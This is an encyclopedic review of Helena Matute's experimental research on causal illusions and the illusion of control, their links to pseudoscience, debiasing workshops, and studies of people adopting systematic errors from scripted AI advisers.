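# Helena Matute's research on causal illusions and its bearing on AI

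## What is an illusion of causality, and when does it arise?

Helena Matute is an experimental psychologist at the University of Deusto in Bilbao, Spain, who studies how people learn about cause and effect. She is best known for her work on the illusion of causality, or causal illusion, which is the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. For example, someone takes a pill for a headache, feels better an hour later and credits the pill, though the headache would have passed anyway. When the supposed cause is the person's own action, psychologists call the error an illusion of control. Matute has studied both illusions since the 1990s. Her collaborators include Ion Yarritu at Deusto and Fernando Blanco, Miguel Vadillo and Itxaso Barberia at universities in Granada, Madrid and Barcelona, respectively. Since about 2020 she has also run experiments on how people respond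 to advice from algorithms.

Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) compare causal illusions with optical illusions in *Illusions of causality*, a review of their group's first twenty years of experiments. An optical illusion fools people with perfectly good eyesight because it arises from the way normal vision works. Similarly, they argue, a causal illusion arises from normal learning. People identify causes by noticing which events occur together. This usually works, because real causes tend to come just before their effects, but it fails when two events coincide by chance. The illusion can persist even when people know better. A football fan who leaves the room just before the team concedes may feel faintly responsible while being quite sure that leaving had no effect. Matute and colleagues conclude that intelligence and personality offer no protection, and that people need controlled experiments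 to correct their intuitions about causes, just as they need a tape measure to correct their intuitions about length.

### The contingency judgment task

Most of the evidence comes from one laboratory procedure, the contingency judgment task. The participant plays a doctor and sees on a screen, one at a time, the records of usually 40 to 50 fictitious patients with the same invented disease. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and then whether the patient recovered. At the end the participant rates how effective the drug was, from 0 (not effective at all) to 100 (totally effective). *Recent advances in the study of the illusion of causality* (Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute, 2023) describes a passive and an active version of the task. In the passive version the participant only watches. In the active version the participant decides whether to give each patient the drug,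 which makes it the natural way to study the illusion of control. Other experiments use the same structure with a different story, such as fertilisers and plants or foods and allergies.

Every patient falls into one of four cells. In cell *a* the patient takes the drug and recovers; in *b* the patient takes it and does not recover; in *c* the patient recovers without it; in *d* there is neither drug nor recovery. From the number of patients in each cell one can work out the contingency, written Δp:

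Δp = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

The first term is the proportion of treated patients who recover, and the second is the proportion of untreated patients who recover. A positive Δp suggests that the drug helps, and a negative Δp suggests that it harms. When Δp is zero, patients recover equally often with and without the drug, and the correct rating is 0. Psychologists call this a null contingency. The second term depends entirely on the cause-absent cases, *c* and *d*, so nobody can judge the drug without them, however many treated patients recover.

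Two imaginary trials with 100 patients each show how different a null contingency can look:

| Trial | *a*: drug, recovery | *b*: drug, no recovery | *c*: no drug, recovery | *d*: no drug, no recovery | Δp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 patients treated, 80% recover | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 64/80 − 16/20 = 0 |
| 20 patients treated, 20% recover | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 4/20 − 16/80 = 0 |

The drug doesn't work in either trial, but a participant sees 64 people take it and recover in the first trial and only four in the second. Judging the first trial correctly takes almost no arithmetic. It requires noticing that 16 of the 20 people who took nothing also recovered, which participants tend to miss.

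### How often the cause and the outcome occur

The two trials differ in outcome density, which is how often the outcome occurs over all cases, and in cause density, which is how often the potential cause is present. Both affect the illusion. In one of the first studies of outcome density, described in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, participants chose on each of 40 trials whether to press a button and then saw whether a light came on. They judged the link between button and light to be stronger when the light came on often, even when pressing made no difference. Later experiments varied cause density in the same way. According to Matute and colleagues, a useless treatment looks more effective when 75% of patients receive it than when 25% do, all else being equal.

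Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2013), in *Interactive effects of the probability of the cue*, set cause density and outcome density each at a high or low value while keeping the contingency null. Participants overestimated the cause most when both densities were high, as in the first row of the table. The two factors are not symmetrical, though, because cause density seems to have little effect unless the outcome is frequent. Blanco and Matute (2019), in *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, let people decide how often to apply a useless agent. Those who applied it more often gave it higher ratings when the outcome occurred in 70% of cases, but there was no reliable relation when it occurred in 30%. The obvious explanation is that people give too much weight to cell *a*, which fills up when both densities are high. That would also explain why the illusion should be especially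 common with remedies that people take often for complaints that clear up by themselves.

The illusion looks very large under favourable conditions. García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2024), in *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*, cite an earlier experiment with both densities at 75%, in which only 3% of participants gave the correct rating of zero and 87% gave 50 or more. Some of this is an artefact of the rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, the right answer is at the very end, which people are reluctant to choose, and random answers average 50. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, therefore compared the usual scale with one that runs from −100 (prevents) through 0 (no effect) to 100 (causes). Their participants watched a light and an unrelated series of electric shocks. With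 both densities at 75%, the mean rating was 57 on the usual scale and 39 on the two-sided one. With both at 50%, so that all four cells were equally full, the means were 43 and 17.

The illusion occurs even without high densities, but it is smaller than most of the literature implies. Most published experiments have used the one-sided scale, so their average ratings are better evidence of differences between groups than of how strongly participants believe the drug works.

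### Acting, and watching someone else act

An experimenter can fix the cause density in the laboratory, but elsewhere people who want an outcome usually set it high themselves by acting often. In *Illusion of Control*, Matute (1996) gave participants outcomes that occurred regardless of what they did. She told some of them to obtain the outcome and others to behave like scientists and find out how much control they had. Those trying to obtain the outcome responded at almost every opportunity and developed a strong illusion of control, while those testing their control responded about half the time and correctly judged that they had little or none.

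Matute explains that the first group never collected the evidence it needed. A person who always acts sees only cells *a* and *b*, so they cannot discover that the outcome would have occurred just as often without the action. The illusion is then a side effect of a sensible strategy, because someone who badly wants a result and loses little by each attempt has good reason to keep trying. The experiment also helped explain why some earlier studies had found that people recognized their lack of control, while others had found that people believed they had control. Researchers had often told the accurate participants to test the relation, and had sometimes explicitly advised them to act on about half of the trials.

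An older explanation, popular in clinical and social psychology, held that the illusion of control protects self-esteem. Losing control is unpleasant, and people defend themselves by believing they have it. Matute's result does not rule this out, because her two groups differed in what they wanted as well as in how often they acted. Those who wanted the outcome had more to lose by admitting they were powerless.

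Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo separated the two factors in experiments published in 2013, using a "yoked" design in which each active participant has a partner who watches the same sequence of events without acting. According to Matute and colleagues' summary, the first experiment found similar illusions in those who gave the drug and those who watched. The second compared the influence of cause density with that of personal involvement. *The illusion of control*, an account on CORDIS, the European Union's research-results site, describes the design. Active participants tried to heal 100 fictitious patients, 80% of whom would recover whatever anyone did. Half of these participants had seven doses of the drug for every ten patients and half had three, so the supply more or less fixed the cause density. Each active participant knew that a partner was following the case on a second screen, which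 should have put some self-esteem at stake.

Participants in the seven-dose condition believed in the drug more than those in the three-dose condition, and in both conditions the observers' ratings matched those of the people they were watching. This counts against the idea that the illusion defends self-esteem, which predicts that the active participants would show it and the observers would not. Having only three doses forced participants to see what happened to untreated patients, and the observers in the next cubicle learned from the same results. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* brings together other findings consistent with this explanation. For instance, people show the illusion when somebody else rolls the dice for them, or when they merely hear that someone took a fake medicine and felt better.

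This is good evidence that the illusion can arise without any threat to self-esteem, but weaker evidence that self-esteem never matters, since failing to heal imaginary patients in front of a fellow participant is mildly humiliating. Matute and colleagues do not claim that cause density accounts for every effect of involvement. They suspect that it accounts for many, because involved people act more, and older studies often failed to report how often their participants had acted. They make the same point about "depressive realism", the finding that depressed people judge their lack of control more accurately than others do. On the self-esteem account, this is because depressed people have lost a protective bias. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo found that it is at least partly because depressed participants act less often and therefore see more of what happens when they do nothing.

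### Does the illusion fade with experience?

If the illusion comes from normal learning, a theory of learning ought to produce it. The usual candidate is a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to account for Pavlovian conditioning:

ΔV = α · β · (λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of the association between a cue, such as the drug, and the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V after one patient. The learning rates α and β depend on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. λ is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, which represents how strongly the learner expected recovery. Those cues gain strength when a patient recovers unexpectedly and lose it when an expected recovery doesn't happen. Another important assumption is that a background cue, the context, is present for every patient, treated or not.

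Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, simulated this rule for a useless drug that three-quarters of patients take and a disease from which three-quarters recover. They set α at 0.4 for the drug and 0.2 for the context, and β at 0.6. Both strengths start at zero. If the first patient takes the drug and recovers, the drug gains 0.4 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.24 and the context gains 0.12. The expectation is now 0.36, so a second such patient is less surprising, and the drug rises to about 0.39 and the context to about 0.20. As treated patients accumulate, the combined strength climbs towards 0.75, the true recovery rate, and the drug has the larger share, so at this stage it looks effective.

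The untreated patients' cases correct the error. Only the context is present in them, and because three in four of these patients also recover, the context's strength gradually rises towards 0.75. The combined strength of drug and context then exceeds the recovery rate among treated patients, so the surprises in treated cases become negative on average and the drug's strength falls back to near zero, which is the value of Δp. The correction is slow when few patients are untreated, and there is less strength to gain when recoveries are rare, so the rule reproduces the effects of both densities. Matute and colleagues ran a similar simulation of the four conditions of the 2013 experiment and found that the error took longest to disappear when both densities were high. They add that the two densities can bias machine-learning algorithms as well as people. Their simulation supports this only for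 one simple rule, and only before the rule has seen enough cases to correct the error.

If this explanation is right, the illusion should disappear once people have seen enough patients. Barberia and colleagues tested this with 150 psychology students. Half rated the drug after seeing 48 patients, and the other half after seeing 288 patients in the same proportions. The two groups' ratings were practically the same, and the group that saw 288 patients still gave the drug an average of 55. The statistical support for "no difference" was moderate, with the data about five times as likely if length of training had no effect as if it had one. The students in the longer condition still credited the drug even though they had learned that people recover without it. When asked to predict each patient's outcome before seeing it, students in the short condition predicted recovery for half of the untreated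 patients, while those in the long condition predicted it for 73% by their last 48 patients.

Answering the same questions repeatedly did lower the ratings. The students who gave a rating after 48 patients went on to see the other 240, answering the questions again after every block of 48, and their final ratings averaged 44. One of the questions was how many out of 100 untreated patients would recover. Barberia and colleagues suspect that answering it repeatedly drew the students' attention to the comparison between treated and untreated patients.

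Not everyone showed even this modest decline. García-Arch and colleagues reanalysed the data and found two groups of participants, one whose ratings fell from block to block and one whose ratings did not change. They then repeated the procedure, with three blocks of 48 patients, on 300 people representative of the British population, of whom 77% kept their illusion and 23% reduced it. In a fourth block, participants could choose which patients to treat. Those who had kept the illusion gave the drug to 71% of patients on average, compared with 40% for the others, so they saw fewer untreated patients, the cases they needed to correct the illusion. Matute and colleagues say that "anyone" can have a causal illusion, but people differ a good deal in how readily they lose it.

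Another family of theories better explains why the illusion persists. People may compare recovery with and without the drug but give less weight to the second figure. If three-quarters of patients recover either way, someone who counts the second figure at 60% of its value will estimate the drug's effect as 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30, whether they have seen 48 patients or 288. This rule cannot explain the effect of cause density, because neither proportion depends on how many patients took the drug, but a related rule that weights the four cells separately can.

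### Is "illusion" the right word?

Unequal weights are arguably often correct, even though they look like a mistake. Suppose that a cause and an outcome each occur in one case out of ten. If they are unrelated, they will occur together in one case out of 100; if they always go together, they will do so in ten out of 100. A single coincidence is therefore ten times as likely if the link is real. A case in which neither occurs is almost no evidence either way, since it happens 81 times in 100 without a link and 90 times in 100 with one. If the cause and outcome each occur nine times out of ten, these figures are reversed, and joint absence is the stronger evidence. So people who expect causes and outcomes to be rare are right to give more weight to cases in which both occur.

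Blanco and Matute illustrate the role of expectations with a doctor who tries a new medicine on ten patients, three of whom recover. The medicine seems useless if the disease is flu but remarkable if it is cancer, because everyone has some idea of how many patients would have recovered anyway. To test the effect of such expectations, they chose a subject about which participants would have none. Participants judged whether a chemical made alien eggs hatch with a certain mutation, which it did not. In the first experiment, with 65 people, some first saw 20 untreated eggs, 14 of which produced mutants. Everyone then saw 50 eggs, 70% of which produced mutants. Those who had learned to expect many mutants rated the chemical at 33 on average, against 51 for the rest. In the second experiment, with 130 people, only 30% of eggs produced mutants in both phases. This time, those who had first seen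 untreated eggs gave the chemical higher ratings, 32 against 24.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains the first result well, because the context would already have acquired associative strength, leaving less for the chemical. It doesn't explain the second well, because exposure to the context alone should lower ratings or leave them unchanged. Both results follow if people weigh each case by how informative it would be given their expectations. However, the second effect only just reached statistical significance, and when Blanco and Matute checked this explanation directly by asking participants to classify each type of case as "coincidence" or "evidence", the answers showed no clear pattern. In *Beyond mediation* (2025), an online experiment with 150 psychology students, expectations did shift judgments of control, both directly and through how often people acted.

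Two findings count against the view that participants are weighing the evidence sensibly in light of their expectations, and so are not under an illusion. Participants may have reasonable expectations, since they rarely see outcomes that occur three-quarters of the time, and a doctor given a new drug has some reason to suppose that it works. But an assumption that events are rare should weaken after 288 patients, most of whom recover, and the ratings did not change. People also contradict their own estimates. In the first alien experiment, participants without prior exposure guessed that 52 of 100 treated eggs and 60 of 100 untreated eggs would produce mutants, yet still rated the chemical as moderately effective. Ng and colleagues saw something similar when all four cells were equal. Their participants put the chance of a shock at 53% with the light and 47% without it, close to the truth,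 but on average still called the light a cause. In such cases, people estimate the two proportions roughly correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about causes from them.

The word "illusion" is still defensible if it describes the belief rather than the person who holds it. The drug does nothing, so the belief that it works is false, even if people had good reasons for weighing the cases as they did. Optical illusions also arise from assumptions that are usually right, and nobody concludes from them that human eyesight is irrational.

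## Does the illusion explain pseudoscience, and can teaching reduce it?

Most colds clear up within days, whether or not the sufferer takes anything for them. Someone who takes a remedy at the start of every cold will see many recoveries after taking it and none without it. Matute, Yarritu and Vadillo (2011), in *Illusions of causality at the heart of pseudoscience*, argued that belief in quack remedies can develop this way, through ordinary learning about causes. If the same process produces the illusion in the laboratory, whatever weakens the illusion there should also weaken belief in quack remedies.

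In their experiment, participants saw testimony from fictitious patients who reported feeling better after a treatment, and came to believe in the treatment. The belief weakened when participants also saw testimony from people who had felt better without it, which supplied the missing cause-absent cases. It also weakened when the researchers asked participants to think about whether the treatment caused the recoveries, rather than how effective it was. It is less clear why the wording matters, but perhaps people are willing to call a treatment effective whenever recovery usually follows it.

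### The circle between use and belief

If this explanation is right, harmless remedies should be the most convincing, because nothing discourages people from taking them. Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014) tested this in *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, using a fictitious medicine that did nothing. Participants used it more often when they thought it had no side effects, and the more often they used it, the more likely they were to believe that it worked. Frequent users again saw few of the untreated cases that could have corrected this belief. On this account, a remedy such as homeopathy is persuasive partly because it is harmless, so its harmlessness may be less reassuring than it seems.

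In their 2015 review, Matute and colleagues extend the point to any drawback of acting, including the money and effort it takes. In *Reducing the causal illusion*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) varied the apparent cost of treatment by telling some online participants that the budget was tight and others that it usually had a surplus. In fact, everyone could afford to treat all 30 patients. In two experiments with about 200 people each, participants on the tight budget treated fewer patients and believed less strongly that the useless drug worked. In a third experiment, the tight-budget group again treated fewer patients, but the difference in belief was not statistically significant.

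People also use a treatment more when they believe it works. When participants judge one drug that works and one that does not, they give the working drug more often, in 82% of cases against 72% in one experiment described below. Someone who wrongly thinks a drug works has the same reason to keep giving it, and so sees even fewer untreated patients. The illusion may also make it harder to recognize better treatments. In another experiment at Deusto, people who had formed a strong belief in a bogus treatment found it harder to learn that a second treatment, given along with it, worked.

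Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this account. In *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* (2019), Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey, who work independently of Matute, cite findings that people believe most strongly in alternative medicine for conditions that often clear up by themselves. The experiments predict this effect of outcome density. But people with a bad back must decide for themselves whether it has improved, whereas the computer tells participants whether each patient recovered. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* (Hartman, 2009) describes quirks of perception and memory that make symptoms seem better when they are not. Some belief in useless remedies may therefore come from misjudging the outcome, which the contingency judgment task cannot capture.

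### Are believers more prone to the illusion?

If people acquire odd beliefs through causal illusions, those who hold many such beliefs should be especially prone to new illusions. Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2015), in *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, tested this with 64 psychology students. Each student judged two fictitious medicines, deciding for each of 40 patients whether to give the medicine. With either medicine, 75% of treated patients recovered. Untreated patients recovered just as often when the medicine was useless, but only 12.5% of them did when it was effective. The students also rated their agreement with 30 statements about the paranormal, such as "Witches do exist."

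Students with stronger paranormal beliefs gave the useless medicine more often (a correlation of 0.39) and rated it as more effective (0.28). Their beliefs made no difference to how they judged the medicine that worked. Once Blanco and colleagues controlled for how often each student had given the useless medicine, the link between paranormal belief and that medicine's rating disappeared. They conclude that believers formed stronger illusions because the information they had gathered was more one-sided.

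This fits the theory, but a correlation of 0.28 means that paranormal beliefs account for only about 8% of the variation in ratings. Oddly, belief in witchcraft and in precognition predicted the ratings, but traditional superstition, which seems closest to a causal illusion, did not reliably do so. The statistical analysis also assumes that frequent use produced the illusion, but some students may have given the medicine often because they already thought it worked.

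Torres, Barberia and Rodríguez-Ferreiro reported a similar link for pseudoscience in 2020. Their volunteers judged whether an ineffective infusion relieved headaches, and those with more pseudoscientific beliefs showed stronger illusions. Using a remedy brings the task closer to those beliefs, but also makes it easier for them to influence the answers. In PsyPost's *The illusion of causality is linked to the belief in pseudoscience*, Torres noted that the volunteers were mostly young and included more women than men, and that a correlation cannot show whether the illusions contribute to the beliefs.

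Causation could well run the other way. Vicente, Blanco and Matute (2023), in *I want to believe*, asked 98 people to judge two fictitious treatments, one described as conventional medicine and the other as alternative, and found that prior beliefs influenced judgments of both. A person may believe in homeopathy because of past illusions, or may think a new remedy works because they already believe in homeopathy. The correlations are compatible with both explanations. Blanco and colleagues themselves call it speculative that paranormal beliefs begin as causal illusions, since researchers cannot observe in a laboratory how participants came to hold those beliefs.

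Many of these beliefs probably come from other people. The paranormal questionnaire covers religion, monsters and visitors from other planets, and few students can have formed their views on these by noticing coincidences. They more likely learned them from parents, friends and films. The theory is more plausible for remedies, because people try them repeatedly and watch what happens. But somebody usually has to recommend the remedy first, and a person who trusts the recommendation already expects it to work. The illusion therefore explains why people keep believing in a remedy better than it explains why they chose it.

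### Teaching people to look at the untreated cases

Matute's group has also tried to teach people to avoid the illusion. Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, ran an 80-minute workshop for 62 teenagers at a technology summer camp. The instructors attached a small, ordinary ferrite bar to each student's wrist and falsely claimed, with plenty of jargon, that it improved physical and mental performance. The students solved mazes while wearing the bar, so they had nothing to compare their performance with. They then did physical exercises without the bar before repeating them with it, so that any benefit of practice looked like an effect of the bar. Afterwards, the instructors explained why a fair test needs a proper comparison and revealed that the bar did nothing.

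Half of the students did the contingency judgment task after the workshop, and half, the control group, did it before. The taught students rated a useless drug 31 out of 100 on average, against 62 in the control group, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. Both groups rated an effective drug just over 70, so the taught students had not simply become suspicious of everything. They gave the useless drug to 56% of patients, compared with 75% in the control group, but this explained only part of the improvement. They also seem to have made better use of what they saw. Barberia and colleagues did not test the students again later, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasted.

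The test also closely resembled the lesson, in which students had just been told to ask how many people recover without a remedy. Barberia, Tubau and colleagues (2018), in *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, therefore taught psychology undergraduates a more general lesson. The students received a character description that was presented as personal but was much the same for everyone, and most found it very accurate. They also tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. People typically guess "increasing by two" and test only sequences that fit, so they never learn that any increasing sequence will do. The instructor then explained both errors and encouraged students to look for evidence against their first idea.

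The 47 students who did the task after the lesson rated a useless drug 0.65 standard deviations lower than the 59 controls, who did it before. They also treated fewer patients, which accounted for their lower ratings. This is better evidence that people can apply a general lesson to a new problem. But the two groups hardly differed in paranormal belief, which averaged 2.26 in the taught group and 2.33 in the control group on a scale from 1 to 7. Only belief in precognition was reliably lower, and the questions about it cover horoscopes, which the instructor had used as an example. This study also had no later test.

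Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, ran the teenagers' workshop in ordinary Spanish schools, using a metal ring instead of the ferrite bar. After a pilot with 287 students, they ran it with 1,668 students in 40 schools. This time the control group attended an equally long workshop on astronomy and space travel, so having visitors and a break from lessons could not alone explain any advantage. Because of pandemic rules, the researchers had to assign whole classes rather than individual students to each group.

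The start of the workshop showed how much a trusted adult can influence students' beliefs. After a technical explanation, a few exercises and some encouraging remarks, 90% of the students asked in the main study said that the ring worked at least a little, and 63% said it worked quite or very well. The result does not separate the effect of the instructor's word from that of the students' own misleading experience, but the two also occur together in everyday life when a pharmacist or a friend recommends a remedy.

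The workshop clearly reduced the illusion. Martínez and colleagues report an effect of d = 0.48, but their test statistics show that this figure is a rank correlation, not a difference of about half a standard deviation. A randomly chosen taught student rates the useless drug lower than a randomly chosen control student does about 74% of the time (counting ties as half). This corresponds to roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so the effect shrank much less between the summer camp and the schools than it appears from the published figures.

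Six months later the researchers retested 257 of the taught students, along with 96 students from the same schools who had never attended the workshop. The new task was about injections that might make aliens harmless, so students could not just repeat what they had learned about medicines. About half of the effect remained, with a taught student now giving the lower rating 63% of the time, but most of the change in behaviour had gone. Just after the workshop, taught students had used the useless drug on 53% of patients, compared with 66% in the control group. Six months later they gave the useless injection to 60% of aliens, and the figure for untaught students was again 66%.

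An effect that lasts six months after a single lesson of about 90 minutes is impressive, but the follow-up is weaker evidence than the main study. It covered only 10 of the 40 schools, and the taught students had all done a contingency judgment task before, while the comparison students had not. That practice may explain some of the taught students' remaining advantage. Matute also co-authored all three teaching studies, so a replication by an independent group would be valuable.

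### Motivation or information?

The workshops combine an entertaining deception, which should make students care about the lesson, with an explanation of what to compare. Vinas and colleagues tried to find out which matters. In the first two of their three experiments, they offered some participants a bonus of up to £2, on top of a £1 fee, for rating the drug accurately. Participants lost two pence of the bonus for each point they rated the drug above zero. The bonus made no detectable difference, whether participants heard about it just before giving the rating or before seeing the first patient. People who think they are already judging sensibly have no reason to change their method when offered a bonus.

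In the third experiment, some participants read a short warning that people often misjudge treatments, with advice to compare recoveries with and without the drug. They treated fewer patients and gave the drug lower ratings. The effect was small, and clear only among participants with a generous budget, who treated more patients to begin with. The warned participants were also asked to find out whether the drug worked, while the others were asked to cure as many patients as possible. The advice may therefore have helped partly by changing people's goal, as in Matute's 1996 experiment. Still, Vinas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chow, Goldwater, Colagiuri and Livesey, who are independent of Matute, in which teaching the scientific method also reduced the illusion without eliminating it.

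Not all information helps reduce the illusion. Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, started from an objection by Peter Lovibond and colleagues to the word "illusion". Participants usually do not know why some patients received the drug. If they suppose doctors gave it to the sickest, equal recovery rates would suggest that it works, and a high rating would be reasonable. Barreiro and colleagues therefore told half their participants that a coin toss decided who received the drug, and showed them the toss for every patient.

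Knowing about the coin made no difference to people's ratings. In the first experiment, with 260 people, those who knew about it rated the useless drug 55 on average, and the rest rated it 53. In the second, also with 260, the researchers explained why random assignment makes the groups comparable and admitted only those who could answer a question about it. The averages were 50 and 48. This counts against Lovibond's explanation, at least as an account of most people's ratings. Matute took no part in the study, but Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia have both published with her, so it is not fully independent of her group.

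The result also helps to explain why the workshops are effective. Half of the patients in these experiments were untreated, so every participant saw what happens without the drug, which people who always act never see. Many still believed that the drug worked. Nearly nine in ten participants said that untreated patients had recovered because the illness had run its course, but most gave the drug at least part of the credit when treated patients recovered. Participants who thought that both groups had recovered for the same reason rated the drug much lower, though they may have given that answer because they had already decided that the drug was useless. People apparently do not compare the two groups just because they know that the comparison would be fair, but the workshops and Vinas's instructions told them to make it.

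The researchers in these studies did not measure whether the students later bought or took fewer useless remedies. MacFarlane, Hurlstone and Ecker came closer in an experiment published in 2018 and described by Barreiro and colleagues, in which participants bid money for a multivitamin. Participants who had learned how people fare with and without it, and that modern diets already provide enough vitamins, were less willing to pay than those given only general information about the product.

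## Do people adopt an AI adviser's errors, and keep them?

Most of the drugs in the experiments described so far did nothing, whereas an AI adviser may be right most of the time and still be wrong about one kind of case every time. Matute's group calls this systematic error AI bias, as opposed to an occasional random mistake. They have studied whether people who work with a biased adviser copy its errors, and whether they keep making them once the advice stops.

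### Copying the labels, and going on without them

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked participants to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue. Each image was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells in random positions. The patient had the disease if most cells were dark and was healthy if most were light (half of the participants learned the opposite rule). After some practice, participants classified 60 images. Some of them saw a label above each image, "positive" or "negative", that supposedly came from an AI system but in fact followed a script. The labels were right for 50 images and wrong for the ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. None of these ten appeared among the first ten images, so participants had time to start trusting the labels.

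In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten critical images, compared with 0.69 for those who didn't. Both groups made almost no errors on the other images, so the wrong labels caused the extra errors. But the assisted students overruled the wrong labels nearly four times out of five. Their number of errors varied widely, so probably many of them rarely went wrong and some usually followed the wrong labels.

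The second experiment, with 199 people online, added 25 images that everyone classified without labels. While the labels were on, assisted participants misclassified 35% of the critical images, compared with 6% for the unassisted group. After the labels stopped, the figures were 18% and 5%. Vicente and Matute call this lasting effect bias inheritance. Five of the new images had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither category was correct under the rule. Participants who had seen the labels put an average of 2.91 of these five in the category that the AI had wrongly given to the critical images, compared with 2.15 for the others.

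In the third experiment, all 197 participants worked both with and without the labels. Vicente and Matute expected people who did the task alone first to resist the wrong labels better. But they misclassified 7% of the critical images when working alone and 37% once the labels appeared, the same rate as people who had the labels from the start. Those who started with the labels still misclassified 33% after the labels stopped. They also gave the AI's category to an average of 3.72 of the five evenly split images, compared with 2.65 for people who had not yet seen any advice. Most participants (80.7%) said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

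Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that persist. People who have been relying on labels may need time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the labels. Errors caused by slow readjustment should decrease as people classify more images, and readjustment does not easily explain responses to the evenly split images, which have no right answer. But errors in the second experiment fell by about half when the labels stopped, so readjustment may well explain part of the effect.

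Participants may also have learned something less specific than a new rule, namely that one diagnosis was more common. The AI's wrong labels all erred in the same direction, so it gave that diagnosis to 40 of the 60 images in the first two experiments. Participants could then have chosen it whenever they were unsure. This would explain why the difficult images were affected and the obvious ones were not.

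Vicente and Matute's unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one, although they write that biased advice can influence people "in the long term". In a later study with the same task, the whole session took about 14 minutes. The original participants were also not clinicians. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* by repeating the procedure with 86 medical students. Students who saw the AI's labels misclassified 35% of the critical images, and 26% after the labels stopped, while the control group misclassified 1% in both phases. The assisted students also gave the AI's category to 76% of the evenly split images, against 39% for the control group.

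Good advice also seemed to have a lasting effect, as the assisted students later made slightly fewer errors than the control group on the images that the AI had labelled correctly. However, the statistical test appears to treat each student's many answers as independent, which makes such a small difference look more certain than it is. The students were in their first or third year, and the task required no medical knowledge, so the study provides little evidence about experienced doctors. The students also never learned whether their diagnoses were right. Doctors sometimes find out from a later test or from what happens to the patient, and this could correct a rule they picked up from a faulty system.

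### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see an AI's advice before making their own judgment may be more likely to adopt its errors. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether judging first helps. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain read witness testimony about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also rated each defendant, and participants could confirm or change its rating. The AI's ratings agreed with the testimony for the first two defendants and contradicted it for the third. Half of the participants gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's rating, and half gave it afterwards.

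In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong rating. But when the AI was right, 63.2% of those who saw its rating first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first.

Judging first did little to protect people's final answers. After seeing the wrong rating, only 43.2% of those who had judged first gave the right answer, not reliably more than the 34.2% in the other group. Wrong advice mostly made people unsure. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating and 58 gave the right answer, so the remaining 67 must have chosen "medium".

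In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers considered nine cases and gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three cases. When the testimony in these cases pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's advice put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, while those who saw the wrong advice first put it at 28. When the testimony pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The order made no reliable difference when the AI was right. Once both groups had seen the wrong advice, only about 30% of each gave the right answer in all three cases.

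A shift of about ten points could be rational, since participants did not know how accurate the system was and an adviser's disagreement is some reason for doubt. Agudo and colleagues recommend that people decide first, the AI then give a second opinion, and a third party settle any disagreement. Their results support using a third party more strongly than having people decide first, though deciding first would at least reveal any disagreement.

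### Do warnings help?

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested this in three experiments with the tissue images. In the first, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people online, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows the share of critical images each group misclassified. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

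| Experiment | Group | With the AI on | With the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | Warned | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Not warned | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | Warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warned, but never assisted | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that it is better to state the error rate than the accuracy, but the groups given these two wordings did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was between students told "20% wrong" and students told neither figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted phase, not after the AI was turned off. The uninformed students followed the advice even though they estimated that 22% of it was wrong, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than the estimates of the two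 informed groups (27% and 35%).

The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third it made almost no difference while the AI was on. After the AI was switched off, only the unwarned participants made significantly more errors than people who had never had its help. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduces bias inheritance. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, and the gap between warned and never-assisted participants (15% against 6%) would have been significant without the correction for multiple comparisons. The warning may help somewhat, but there is little reason to think it makes people as accurate as those who never saw the advice.

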